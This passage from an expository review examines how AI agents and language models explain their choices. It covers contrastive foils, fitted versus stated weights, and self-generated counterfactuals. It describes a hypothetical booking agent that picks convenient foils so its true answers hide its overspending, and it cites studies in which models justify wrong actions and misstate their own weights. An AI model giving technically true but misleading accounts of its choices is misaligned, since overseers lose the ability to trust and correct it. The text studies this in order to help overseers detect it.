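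Besch and Gerstenberg also asked four language models the questions, 50 times per scenario. The foil that Llama-3.1-70B chose most often matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2's did in 10. Two smaller models matched in 6 and 5, and picking at random would match in about 5. None of the four is among the strongest models now, so newer ones may do better.

Even the two better models were poor at reproducing how divided people were. Llama's cross-entropy was 1.65 and GPT-5.2's was 1.75, where lower is better, and both were worse than the 1.10 from treating all three options as equally likely. This is probably because the models kept giving the same answer where people disagreed. A booking agent with this habit would answer one version of the manager's question as if there were no other. People disagreed enough that even an agent that always chose the most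 popular foil would often misread an individual.

The experiment had no real asker, so it measured participants' agreement about what the question meant, not whether they had understood it correctly. Participants also had to assume that the asker knew what they knew. A manager usually knows less than the agent about the available flights, and this affects the answer as well as the foil. In an example from *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025), Alice explains her tan to Bob by saying that she has just been in Rome. This is a good answer unless Bob already knows she was there, or knows that it rained there all week.

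The scenarios also leave out the hardest part of guessing a foil when objectives conflict, which is working out which objective the person asking has in mind. The options differed in who acted, what they did, how they did it, what they did it to, or whether they acted at all. By that standard, "rather than another flight" would be a good guess at what the manager meant, but the agent still wouldn't know whether the manager was thinking of a cheaper flight or an earlier one.

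### Answering for every foil

An agent that can't tell which foil the asker meant could answer for all of them. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses this approach for belief-desire-intention agents, which choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. In the main example, an agent wants coffee. It can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, better free coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the full explanation contains six reasons:

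- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- A staff card was available.
- It had a card of its own.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It prefers using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the asker adds "instead of a colleague's card", the only reasons left are that the agent had a card of its own and prefers using it. This answer omits the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee, the only reason that reflects a tradeoff between price and quality. If the foil is going to the shop, Winikoff's rules give all six reasons. If the asker names no foil, the system combines its answers for every alternative it could have started on instead, which again gives all six. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) describes a related method for systems that reason with conflicting arguments, which constructs the missing foil from those conflicts.

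Naming the foil shortens an explanation more in complicated cases. Winikoff generated 1,000 random sets of goals and plans and compared full explanations with contrastive ones for named foils. Once the full explanations had more than ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed about the same, however long the full ones became.

People did not always prefer the shorter, contrastive explanation. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 participants, who saw three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred the contrastive explanation in the first two scenarios and the full explanation in the next two, and had no clear preference in the last two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to flipping it by throwing, so it left out the fact that the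 pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that people may not have had throwing in mind as the alternative.

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. For the pancake robot, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. But neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none.

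More trust helps an overseer only if the agent deserves it. Winikoff describes both systems as trustworthy, so the experiment couldn't show whether a contrastive explanation would help people notice a bad choice. People who saw contrastive explanations felt they understood the system significantly better in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.04). With six comparisons, one result like that could easily be chance.

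### Choosing a foil to correct a mistake

A system can also choose the foil by predicting what people will get wrong. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) with 628 people, who chose the best of seven forms of exercise for fictional characters. The correct answer came from a weighted sum of how well each exercise suited the character's fitness, goals and preferences, with weights fitted to an expert's choices. The researchers fitted a second set of weights to 20 non-experts' choices and used these to predict the most likely wrong answer, which became the foil.

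One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates and says that many people would choose resistance training. It concedes that resistance training may be better for building muscle, but says pilates does more for flexibility. This explanation shows people which objectives conflict, but not how much weight the AI gives each one.

Participants did 14 of these tasks with help from the AI, or with no AI in one group. They then did five on their own. These are the results, adjusted for how well people did before the experiment:

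| Help received | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Explanation with a predicted foil | 47% |
| Explanation with the participant's own answer as the foil | 43% |
| Explanation with a random foil | 41% |
| Explanation without a foil | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

People learned significantly more from an explanation with a predicted foil than from one without a foil (p = 0.02). The advantage over a random foil was less certain (p = 0.09), although Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was usually reasonable enough to consider. People who compared the AI's answer with their own learned about as much as those who saw a predicted foil, but they felt less competent and less free to choose.

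None of the foils protected people from bad advice. In four of the 14 tasks, the AI recommended the wrong exercise by design. People followed this advice 58% of the time with a predicted foil, 58% with no foil and 59% when the foil was their own answer. Earlier studies had found that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to commit to an answer first. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this didn't help here because arguing directly against people's own answers made the AI more persuasive.

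The predicted foils may instead have failed because they were even worse than the AI's recommendation whenever it was wrong, so people may have settled for the better of two bad options. The study wasn't designed to test weak foils, and people who saw no foil followed the bad advice just as often, so it doesn't show that a weak foil does extra harm. Seeing a foil did affect which alternatives people considered. Participants who rejected the AI's recommendation were more likely to choose the foil if they had seen it, whether it was predicted or random.

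### Foils that are easy to beat

The man who explained why he was using a knife on his hand by comparing it with a fire chose an absurd foil. A booking agent could do the same thing with a plausible one. Suppose the company is willing to pay up to $40 to save an hour of travel, but the agent's weights make it pay up to $100. It has four flights to choose from:

| Flight | Price | Hours | Total at the agent's rate | Total at the company's rate |
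|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | $420 | 3 | $720 | $540 |
| Direct, leaving later | $425 | 3 | $725 | $545 |
| One stop | $300 | 5 | $800 | $500 |
| Two stops | $400 | 7 | $1,100 | $680 |

The agent books the first direct flight, although the one-stop flight would be better for the company. When the manager asks why, the agent says it chose the direct flight over the one with two stops because it saves four hours and costs only $20 more. The figures are correct, and the answer is faithful because they are why the direct flight scored higher. But the answer only shows that the agent will pay at least $5 to save an hour, which the company would also do.

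If the agent had compared its choice with the one-stop flight, the manager would have seen it pay $120 to save two hours, or $60 an hour, which is more than the company allows. The agent could choose similar foils after every trip and give the manager hundreds of true answers without revealing that it spends too much.

The agent may have guessed, without intending to deceive anyone, that the manager had the two-stop flight in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that explainers may favour foils for which they can give a coherent explanation. If so, an agent would tend to guess foils that make its choice easy to defend.

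Counterfactual explanations describe what would have to change for a program to reach a different decision. They can leave a lot of room for this kind of selection, because there are usually many to choose from. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) compares explanations from several algorithms for one rejected loan application. One algorithm changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only their other investments, and a third changed all 14 details, including the applicant's sex. Having a choice can be useful if the person explaining and the person asking want the same thing, as when data scientists debug their own company's program, but it is more dangerous when a bank wants to hide discrimination.

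In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that rejects a woman's loan application and tells her she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The bank claims to prefer explanations that change as few details as possible, so by its own rule it should have given her the explanation about her sex.

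In an experiment with income data, Hinns and colleagues tried to catch a provider that claimed to follow the same rule but avoided explanations involving sex, marital status or family relationships. The first ten cases showed nothing suspicious, but in eight of the first 100, the provider's explanation changed more details than necessary. An auditor who checked ten of those 100 at random would miss all eight about four times in ten.

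Comparing averages was no more reliable. Hinns and colleagues generated explanations in 100 matched pairs of runs, one with the restriction and one without. In 25 pairs, the restricted explanations changed fewer details on average, so the provider that was hiding something looked better. A provider can also look at the explanations before announcing a rule that favours the one it wants to give. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the rule in advance instead of relying on auditors to detect selection afterwards.

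### Who should choose the foil

Besch and Gerstenberg and Winikoff both suggest having the questioner name the foil. If the manager asks why the agent didn't book the one-stop flight, the agent can't answer about the two-stop flight instead. But the manager has to know that the one-stop flight exists. Asking about "a cheaper flight" isn't specific enough, because the agent could still pick the two-stop flight, much as a planner can complete a user's foil in a way that favours its own plan. The manager could instead ask about the cheapest flight that takes less than six hours, which here is the one-stop flight.

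Naming the foil doesn't guarantee that the manager will judge the answer well. In the exercise study, people whose own answer was the foil followed wrong advice as often as everyone else. The manager would do better to calculate the $60 an hour and compare it with the company's limit than to judge whether the agent's reasons sound convincing.

The agent can also state which foil it assumed. This takes very little effort and lets the manager correct a misunderstanding. If the agent starts by comparing fares, for example, the manager can reply that the problem was the agent's failure to ask the traveller. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018) suggests that a system could learn from such corrections which foils people want in different situations. But stating the foil does little to prevent the agent from choosing a convenient one. The agent in the example said it was comparing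 the direct flight with the two-stop flight, and the manager had no reason to object.

A third remedy is to make the agent compare its choice with the next-best option. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) propose this in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* for language models that explain the actions of another agent, which adjusts electricity generation. They gave three language models 20 cases each. In every case, the agent had adjusted generation in the wrong direction, although its own planner rated an action in the opposite direction as better. The models justified the wrong action in 80% to 95% of cases.

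The instructions probably encouraged this, since asking why the agent had chosen the action implied that it had a good reason. Requiring a comparison with the next-best action would at least have made the models consider the better one, though a model that can justify a wrong action might also find reasons to prefer it to a better one. Raval and colleagues say this remedy should be tested first, but they did not evaluate any of the remedies they proposed.

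The next-best option can also be a poor foil. In the flight example, the agent's second choice is the later direct flight, which costs $5 more and takes just as long. Comparing the two doesn't show how much the agent will pay to save time, and real flight listings contain many near-duplicates like this. The agent's second choice also isn't always the alternative people have in mind. Buçinca and colleagues found that the second-best exercise under the expert's weights matched the predicted human foil only 63% of the time. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* uses the second most likely outcome as its foil and acknowledges that users may want a different contrast.

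A better rule for the booking agent would be to compare its choice with the cheaper flight that saves the most money per extra hour. The one-stop flight saves $60 per extra hour and the two-stop flight saves $5, so the agent would have to discuss the one-stop flight. The company can set this rule in advance without knowing the agent's weights. The agent could still evade the rule by leaving the one-stop flight off its list, but the company could check for this by running its own fare search for a sample of trips. This is much easier than checking counterfactual explanations, because the number of flights on a given day is limited.

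But a rule for ranking flights can't produce "asking the traveller first" as the foil. The agent can compare asking with booking only if its designers gave it the option to ask and a way to score that option. The manager has to raise that alternative, and the true answer may be that the agent had no way to ask.

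## Language models asked how much each consideration weighed

The booking agent's designers could look up how it weighed time against money, which was $100 for each hour saved. Companies now give jobs like this to language models, which have no such number written down. A language model can still report how heavily it weighed each consideration, but the report might be accurate or might just be what a sensible traveller would say. The same doubt applies to contrastive answers. If a model says it chose the direct flight over the one-stop flight because time mattered more than money, the overseer needs some way to check whether that is true.

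Researchers test this in four steps:

1. Have the model make many choices between pairs of options that differ on the same attributes, such as price and travel time.
2. Estimate the weights that best account for those choices. These are the fitted weights.
3. In a separate conversation, ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute. These are the stated weights.
4. Compare the two.

If the model made its choices and reported its weights in the same conversation, it could work out the weights by rereading its choices, as any outsider could.

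The delivery robot always chose the best plan under its weights, so each choice ruled out some weights completely. Language models are less regular, and may answer the same question differently on another occasion. Researchers therefore often use logistic regression, which assumes only that the model tends to choose the option with the higher weighted sum. If *p* is the probability of choosing option A over option B, and *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are A's advantages over B on each attribute, the regression looks for the weights that best fit

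log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ.

When the two options come out equal, the right-hand side is zero and the model is equally likely to choose either. The further A is ahead, the closer *p* gets to 1.

### Preferences that researchers trained in

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran this test on weights they had instilled in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models that are now old. They made up 100 agents with borrowed names, each facing one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo, and Jason Bourne for a central vacuum system. Every decision involved five attributes, and each agent had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

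The researchers trained each model on 50 choices by each agent, or 5,000 in all, without showing it the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices on behalf of each agent. The weights fitted to these choices correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. To get the stated weights, the researchers showed the models more pairs of options and asked them to report how heavily they had weighted each attribute, but not which option they preferred. They averaged ten reports for each agent.

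The stated weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 and 0.50. Common sense can't explain these correlations, because the weights were random. Common sense could have helped a little if the models had kept some of their original preferences, so the researchers also asked the models the same questions before any training. Those answers were almost unrelated to the trained models' weights.

In a second round of training, the researchers gave the models examples of accurate reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, which raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. To test whether this training also helped with preferences they had not trained into the models, they added 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had to infer what each of these characters would like.

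| Weights | Who reported them | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in | Original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained in | Trained model, before practice | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained in | Trained model, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Model's own | Trained model, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Model's own | Trained model, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of between people's stated and fitted weights is about 0.80. The results for the models' own weights are probably the most relevant to an overseer, since few real agents will have learned their priorities from a researcher's list. But they are also harder to interpret, because general knowledge could explain part of the match between stated and fitted weights. A model's ideas about what Jean Valjean wants from a cereal may be much like anyone else's.

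These correlations also provide limited evidence about tradeoffs. An overseer needs the size of each weight to work out an exchange rate, and although the models may well have reported sizes as well as directions, the correlations don't show how accurately they reported sizes. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 on ceiling height and −10 on noise, and the model reports −50 on each. Both directions are right, but the exchange rate is wrong by a factor of eight. If the fitted weights are spread as evenly as the random ones, a model that got every direction right and gave every attribute the same size would achieve a correlation of about 0.87. With equal sizes, getting the direction right for 81% of attributes would be enough for a correlation of 0.54, and 93% would be enough for 0.75.

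### Where an accurate report comes from

A model's report can be accurate without coming from the process that made the choice. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that training a model to make Macbeth's choices may also store a fact about him in the model, such as his dislike of high ceilings. The model could then retrieve this fact when asked, without monitoring how it decides. Plunkett and colleagues accept that their experiments don't rule this out.

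A stored description of how a model chooses can go out of date, though an overseer might not mind relying on one while it is true. If later training changed how the model chooses but not the description, the model would go on reporting the weight it used to give each consideration.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looked for the difference inside models trained on a similar task with made-up characters. Models trained only on choices, with no examples of reporting, could eventually report their preferences accurately. As training went on, the learned preferences moved to earlier layers. This fits the hypothesis that a model can only report a preference if it is stored where the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words can access it.

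The paper also estimated how much each part of the network contributed when the model was deciding and when it was reporting. The two patterns were significantly more alike in models whose reports were accurate. Comparing them might eventually let overseers check a model's reports without fitting weights to its choices, but so far this applies only to this restricted setting, and the overseer would need access to the network.

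### Missed illness against false alarms

Jason Bourne knew how loud each vacuum cleaner was, but a doctor deciding whether a patient has heart disease can't be certain. The doctor's choice reflects both how likely they think the disease is and how bad it would be to miss it. A model that diagnoses illness readily might put a lot of weight on avoiding missed cases, or it might overestimate how likely the disease is.

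Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate the two by asking for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. For each patient, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If *p* is the model's probability that the patient has the condition, the expected costs are:

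- (1 − *p*) × *c*(false alarm) for diagnosing it
- *p* × *c*(missed illness) for ruling it out
- *c*(deferral) for deferring

The researchers assumed the probability of each action is proportional to exp(−expected cost), which is logistic regression extended to three options. They found the three costs that made the observed decisions most likely. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, as with the van's weights.

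Suppose the fitted costs are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferral. A model that always minimised its expected cost would rule out the condition when its probability was below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50%, and defer in between. If the model reported that a missed illness costs 10, it should rule out the condition only below 5%. For a patient with an 8% chance of illness, the fitted costs therefore predict that the model will rule out the condition, while the stated costs predict that it will defer.

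Yamin and colleagues made this comparison for every patient. They asked each model for its costs in general and for specific patients, then counted how often each set of costs predicted the actual decision:

| Model | Stated in general | Stated for the patient | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
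| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The costs stated by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched fewer decisions than picking one of the three actions at random, which would match a third. Compared with the fitted costs, all the models tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. The fitted ratios were fairly robust to errors in the probabilities. Adding noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical ratio by no more than 2.5%.

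The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions used to test them. They also predict well when a model nearly always makes the same decision. On the diabetes task, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its fitted costs in 98.6% of cases and its stated costs in none, probably because it deferred almost every time, as some models did. On the heart disease task, however, the costs Llama stated for each patient predicted 68% of its decisions, while its fitted costs predicted 49.5%.

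### What the models were asked

The wording of the questions makes the gap harder to interpret. The prompts asked what the relative costs "should be", not what costs the model was using, so the model may have sincerely described what a good doctor would do. A doctor might think that missing heart disease should count ten times as much as a false alarm, yet not act on that belief. If the model is doing the same, the fault is in its decisions, and training it to report its weights more accurately would not improve them.

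Deferral has a similar problem. The decision prompt asked whether the model *could* make a decision about the patient, and the researchers counted "no" as deferral. But when they asked for the costs, they described deferral as choosing to send the patient for further testing. A model might be confident enough to answer "yes" and still rate a test as worth the money.

An overseer can avoid some of this by asking the model both what weights it used and what weights it ought to use. If the two answers agree with each other but not with the model's choices, the problem is probably more than confusion about the wording.

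### Giving the model its costs

Another option is to tell the model which costs to use instead of relying on its own. Yamin and colleagues put three costs in the prompt, then fitted the costs again from the new decisions. The fitted ratios usually moved towards the given ones, but often stopped short or overshot. GPT-5 with high reasoning ended up close to the target most often, but its ratios still moved in the wrong direction 12.5% of the time. This rose to 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1's ratios moved in the wrong direction more often than any other model's.

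The researchers also predicted how much each instruction would reduce the cost of the model's mistakes. Their predictions correlated with the actual reductions at 0.56 when they assumed the model would adopt the given costs, and at 0.91 when they used the costs fitted after the instruction. So the models seem to have behaved fairly predictably, but under costs that only partly matched those in the prompt. If a hospital tells a model that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the model later cites that figure to explain a decision, the hospital can't assume that the figure had its full effect.

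In another of their experiments, the researchers put the probability of illness in the prompt. This ought to change a model's view of the risk, but not how bad it considers a missed case. Yet the models generally deferred less, as though they now considered deferral worse, even when the probability was the model's own estimate from a separate conversation. The models also became more consistent. When GPT-5 with high reasoning saw its own estimate, its choices matched the weights newly fitted to them in every case, up from 75% without the estimate, but these weights differed from the ones that described it before.

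### Whether there are stable weights to report

A model's report of how much it weighs a consideration can be false only if there is a fact for the report to get wrong. If a model weighs risk heavily in one conversation and lightly in the next, no single number would accurately describe how much it weighs risk.

Within one type of question, language models seem to have something like weights. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four small models, each in two reasoning settings, choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. Weights fitted to the models' choices on some of these problems predicted 80.4% of their choices on new ones. The models also named the most important attribute for each choice, but their answer matched the attribute with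 the largest fitted contribution only 61.0% of the time.

The models disagreed with the fit more often when the two largest contributions were similar (42% of cases) than when one was clearly larger (11%). Some of the matches are probably luck. If the levels were random, each option would be better on only about 1.5 of the four attributes on average, so a model could often match the fit by naming any advantage of the option it had chosen. That would satisfy Lipton's difference condition, but it wouldn't identify the advantage that mattered most.

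Freedman and Toni also tested the named attributes more directly. In 314 cases where the model's answer and the fit pointed to different attributes, they removed one of the two from the description of both options. Removing the attribute identified by the fit changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. So the fit was usually more likely to be right, but the named attribute was often relevant too. In a version with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models named it in fewer than 1% of cases.

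Asking about the same tradeoff in a different way gives less encouraging results. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of what a user wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay at most $500 for one flight and $400 for another. If asked directly how much cheaper the second flight would have to be for the user to find both equally good, the model should answer $100.

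The two methods gave significantly different answers in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. They favoured different offers in one of 48 comparisons for GPT-5.5 and six of 48 for Claude Opus 4.8. Ford and colleagues also looked for the set of dollar values that best fitted all of a model's answers, letting each item have any value. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. A weighted sum of attributes is more restrictive, so it couldn't have fitted better.

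The models were making judgements on behalf of a user, as a booking agent must. People are also inconsistent about money, and the study didn't test them on the same questions, so it doesn't show that the models are worse. But if an agent values the same hour differently depending on how someone asks, it has no single exchange rate between time and money to disclose.

### Allowing a model to answer "it depends"

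Many studies force a model to pick one of two options, so it gives an answer even when it has no real preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined how much this matters. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first by how 24 models compared them in the abstract and then by how the models chose in 3,000 dilemmas. They measured how well the two rankings agreed.

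When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers ignored those answers. An overseer who saw only the first figure would conclude that the model misdescribes its values, but the second suggests that it describes its strong preferences quite well. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlations for many of them fell to around zero or below, because so few definite choices remained to rank.

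The models took these neutral options at least 48% of the time in the abstract comparisons, and some took them nearly every time. It seems a mistake to treat all of these answers as missing data, because whether truthfulness outweighs privacy probably depends on whose secret it is and who wants to know. A model that answers "it depends" may be describing itself more accurately than one that reports a weight. An overseer can't test that answer as it stands, but can ask what it depends on and then vary that.

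Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking before presenting the dilemmas. This didn't reliably make the models' choices match their rankings, and the Claude models' choices matched less than before.

### From questionnaires to situations with consequences

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested whether an overseer could measure how much a model weighs each consideration once, with a good questionnaire, and then rely on the result. They fitted the weights that three open models gave to their own earnings, their partner's earnings, inequality and the environment, once for a set of 15 choice tasks, mostly standard ones from economics and psychology, and again for three games about shared resources. The fitting method allowed for short-sighted planning and random mistakes,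 so that neither would look like selfishness.

In the questionnaire tasks, all three models' choices gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own, but in the games they gave their partner's earnings almost no weight. The weight they gave the environment also fell. Both results come from choices, so inaccurate self-description doesn't explain the gap. The models' priorities seemed to change once several objectives competed and another player was involved.

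Instructions didn't remove the difference. Models told to care only about the environment should have had an environmental weight of 1. Their average fitted weight was 0.985 in a game about avoiding a collective loss, 0.879 in one about contributing to a public good, and 0.423 in one about harvesting a common resource. The last figure may be low partly because restraint in that game can protect both the resource and the player's own income, so the same choice can fit either goal.

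But Abels and colleagues found that a model of behaviour fitted to one game still helped predict choices in the others. This suggests that an overseer should measure an agent's tradeoffs in situations that resemble its work, and measure them again when the work changes.

### When asking for a reason changes the choice

Asking for an explanation can change the choice that the overseer wants explained. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models choices between gambles. They asked for the choice alone, the choice with a one-sentence explanation, or the choice with a short mathematical explanation. Asking for an explanation changed the choices of conversational models most. A one-sentence explanation usually moved their choices toward the option with the higher average payoff, while a mathematical explanation often undid part of this shift. More than half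 of the models trained for reasoning were stable, although two changed significantly when asked for a mathematical explanation.

Ge and colleagues didn't test whether it matters if the model decides or explains first. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) did, in an experiment on affordable housing with three small models. It compared each model's choices with those it made when nobody asked for a reason:

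| Model | Same choice when it chose first | Same choice when it explained first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

A language model writes its answer from left to right, so an explanation can influence the choice only if it comes before the choice. Being told to explain the choice afterwards may still affect it, as the figure for Phi-4 suggests.

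The overseer therefore has to decide whether to ask for an explanation before or after the model chooses. Asking afterward leaves the choice mostly undisturbed, but the explanation played no part in making it. An explanation written first may have helped produce the choice, but asking for it may also have changed what the model chose. If the agent normally acts without explaining itself, an audit that asks for reasons first may be testing a different policy from the one in use.

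The simplest remedy is to use the same format in the audit as in operation. If the booking agent must give a reason before each booking, the overseer should fit the agent's weights to choices it makes after giving reasons. If the agent normally books without giving reasons, the overseer should fit the weights to those bookings and ask for reasons in separate copies of the conversation.

### Holding a model to its reason

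Suppose a language model now plans the van's routes. It takes the ring road rather than the town centre and explains that the lower risk was worth the delay. As before, this choice implies a rate of at least 1.2 minutes per collision. Tomorrow, the overseer offers it a safer road that adds two minutes and prevents four expected collisions per 10,000 trips. That road adds only half a minute per collision prevented, so the model should take it.

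That prediction follows only if the model uses the same weights for both pairs. If its weights depend on how the question is worded, or on whether the prompt includes a probability, then its earlier answer implies nothing about what it will choose now. The model could take the quicker road without contradicting itself, and the overseer could not show that the reason was false.

Before treating a contradiction as evidence, the overseer has to check how consistently the model chooses. This is easy to do with software, by repeating the original question many times, changing the order of the two roads and varying the wording. If the model takes the ring road in nine out of ten repeats, one contradictory choice on a new pair would mean little. But if the overseer tried five new pairs where the choice should be at least as clear, and the model took the quicker road on three or more, random variation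 would produce that result less than 1% of the time.

If the model is too erratic for this, that is still useful for the overseer to know. An explanation that cites a weight is misleading if the weight won't apply to the next choice, even if the explanation was accurate for this one.

Asking the model for the rate itself also helps. The overseer can then look for pairs where the stated rate and the fitted rate predict different choices, as with the patient who had an 8% chance of illness, and see which choice the model makes.

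Fitted weights usually predict a model's choices better than its stated weights do, but asking is still useful because a regression can only find weights for the attributes that somebody thought to include. If the model avoids the town centre because of a street market, and the overseer recorded only minutes and collisions, the fitted weights will make this look like caution. If asked, the model might mention the market, and the overseer could then add it to the comparison.

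When the stakes are high, it may be better not to rely on the model to weigh the considerations. A hospital could ask the model only for the probability of illness, and have an ordinary program combine it with weights the hospital has chosen for each outcome. The program could answer rather-than questions as reliably as the delivery robot, because its weights would be in the code. The hospital would still have to check the model's probabilities against what happened to the patients.

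## Language models asked what would have changed their answer

An overseer who asks a model why it took the ring road rather than the town centre gets an answer that cites something that actually happened, such as a cause that satisfies Lipton's difference condition. If the overseer doubts the model's account of its weights, they can ask instead what would have had to be different for the model to take the town centre. The answer describes a hypothetical situation in which the model would have chosen the foil, and is easier to check. If the model replies that it would have taken the town centre with six expected collisions per 10,000 trips instead of nine, the overseer can change the nine to a six, run the model again and see which road it takes.

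Researchers call such an answer a self-generated counterfactual. Miller uses "counterfactual question" to mean the rather-than question, so the terms are easy to confuse. The second run has to be in a new conversation, because seeing its first answer could influence the model. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reported early tests of this kind, and the results depended heavily on the model and the task.

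### Changes that overshoot and changes that fall short

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven older models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models were asked whether a person earns more than $50,000, given their age and education; whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors; and whether a patient has heart disease, given four facts such as age and blood pressure. For each question, the researchers built a table of every combination of these details, with between 1,600 and 1,936 rows, and had each model answer every row, so they knew exactly which changes would flip each model's answer.

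The researchers then asked the models to change the details of each row so that the models would give the opposite answer, and measured the validity and minimality of these changes. Validity is the percentage of changes that flipped the answer. Minimality is how close a valid change comes to the smallest one that would have worked. The researchers report how far the change exceeded that smallest one, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two rows, so 0 means the change was as small as possible.

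When the models could make any change, they nearly always flipped the answer, but with much larger changes than necessary. o3 flipped it every time on all three questions, but exceeded the necessary change by an average of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To push a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the biggest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, 46% of the time.

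When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one too small to alter their answer. Average validity on the income question fell from 97% to 36%. o3's validity fell to around 40%, though its valid changes were now only 0.01 to 0.02 larger than necessary. No model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any question.

The models may have failed because they didn't consider how they themselves would answer. In 30 reasoning records from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model often wrote about the threshold of some other model that it couldn't inspect. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%. Unstable answers don't explain the failures. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of the changes that had originally failed did so with every wording. The arithmetic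 wasn't too hard for the best models either, since o3 always identified the closest of four rows correctly.

### What an excessive change hides

An overseer may still learn very little about an exchange rate from a valid change. Suppose the model that plans the van's routes accepts two minutes of delay per collision prevented, but the overseer doesn't know this. As before, choosing the ring road (26 minutes, 4 expected collisions) over the town centre (20 minutes, 9) shows only that the rate is at least 1.2 minutes per collision.

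The overseer asks how low the town centre's expected collisions would have to be for the model to switch. If the answer is *x*, the town centre would still save six minutes but add only *x* − 4 collisions. When *x* is above 4, the rate is at most 6/(*x* − 4) minutes per collision if the model switches, and at least that if it refuses.

| Expected collisions in the model's answer | Does the model switch? | What the rerun shows about its rate |
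|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Nothing |
| 5 | Yes | At most 6 |
| 6.9 | Yes | At most about 2.1 |
| 7.5 | No | At least about 1.7 |

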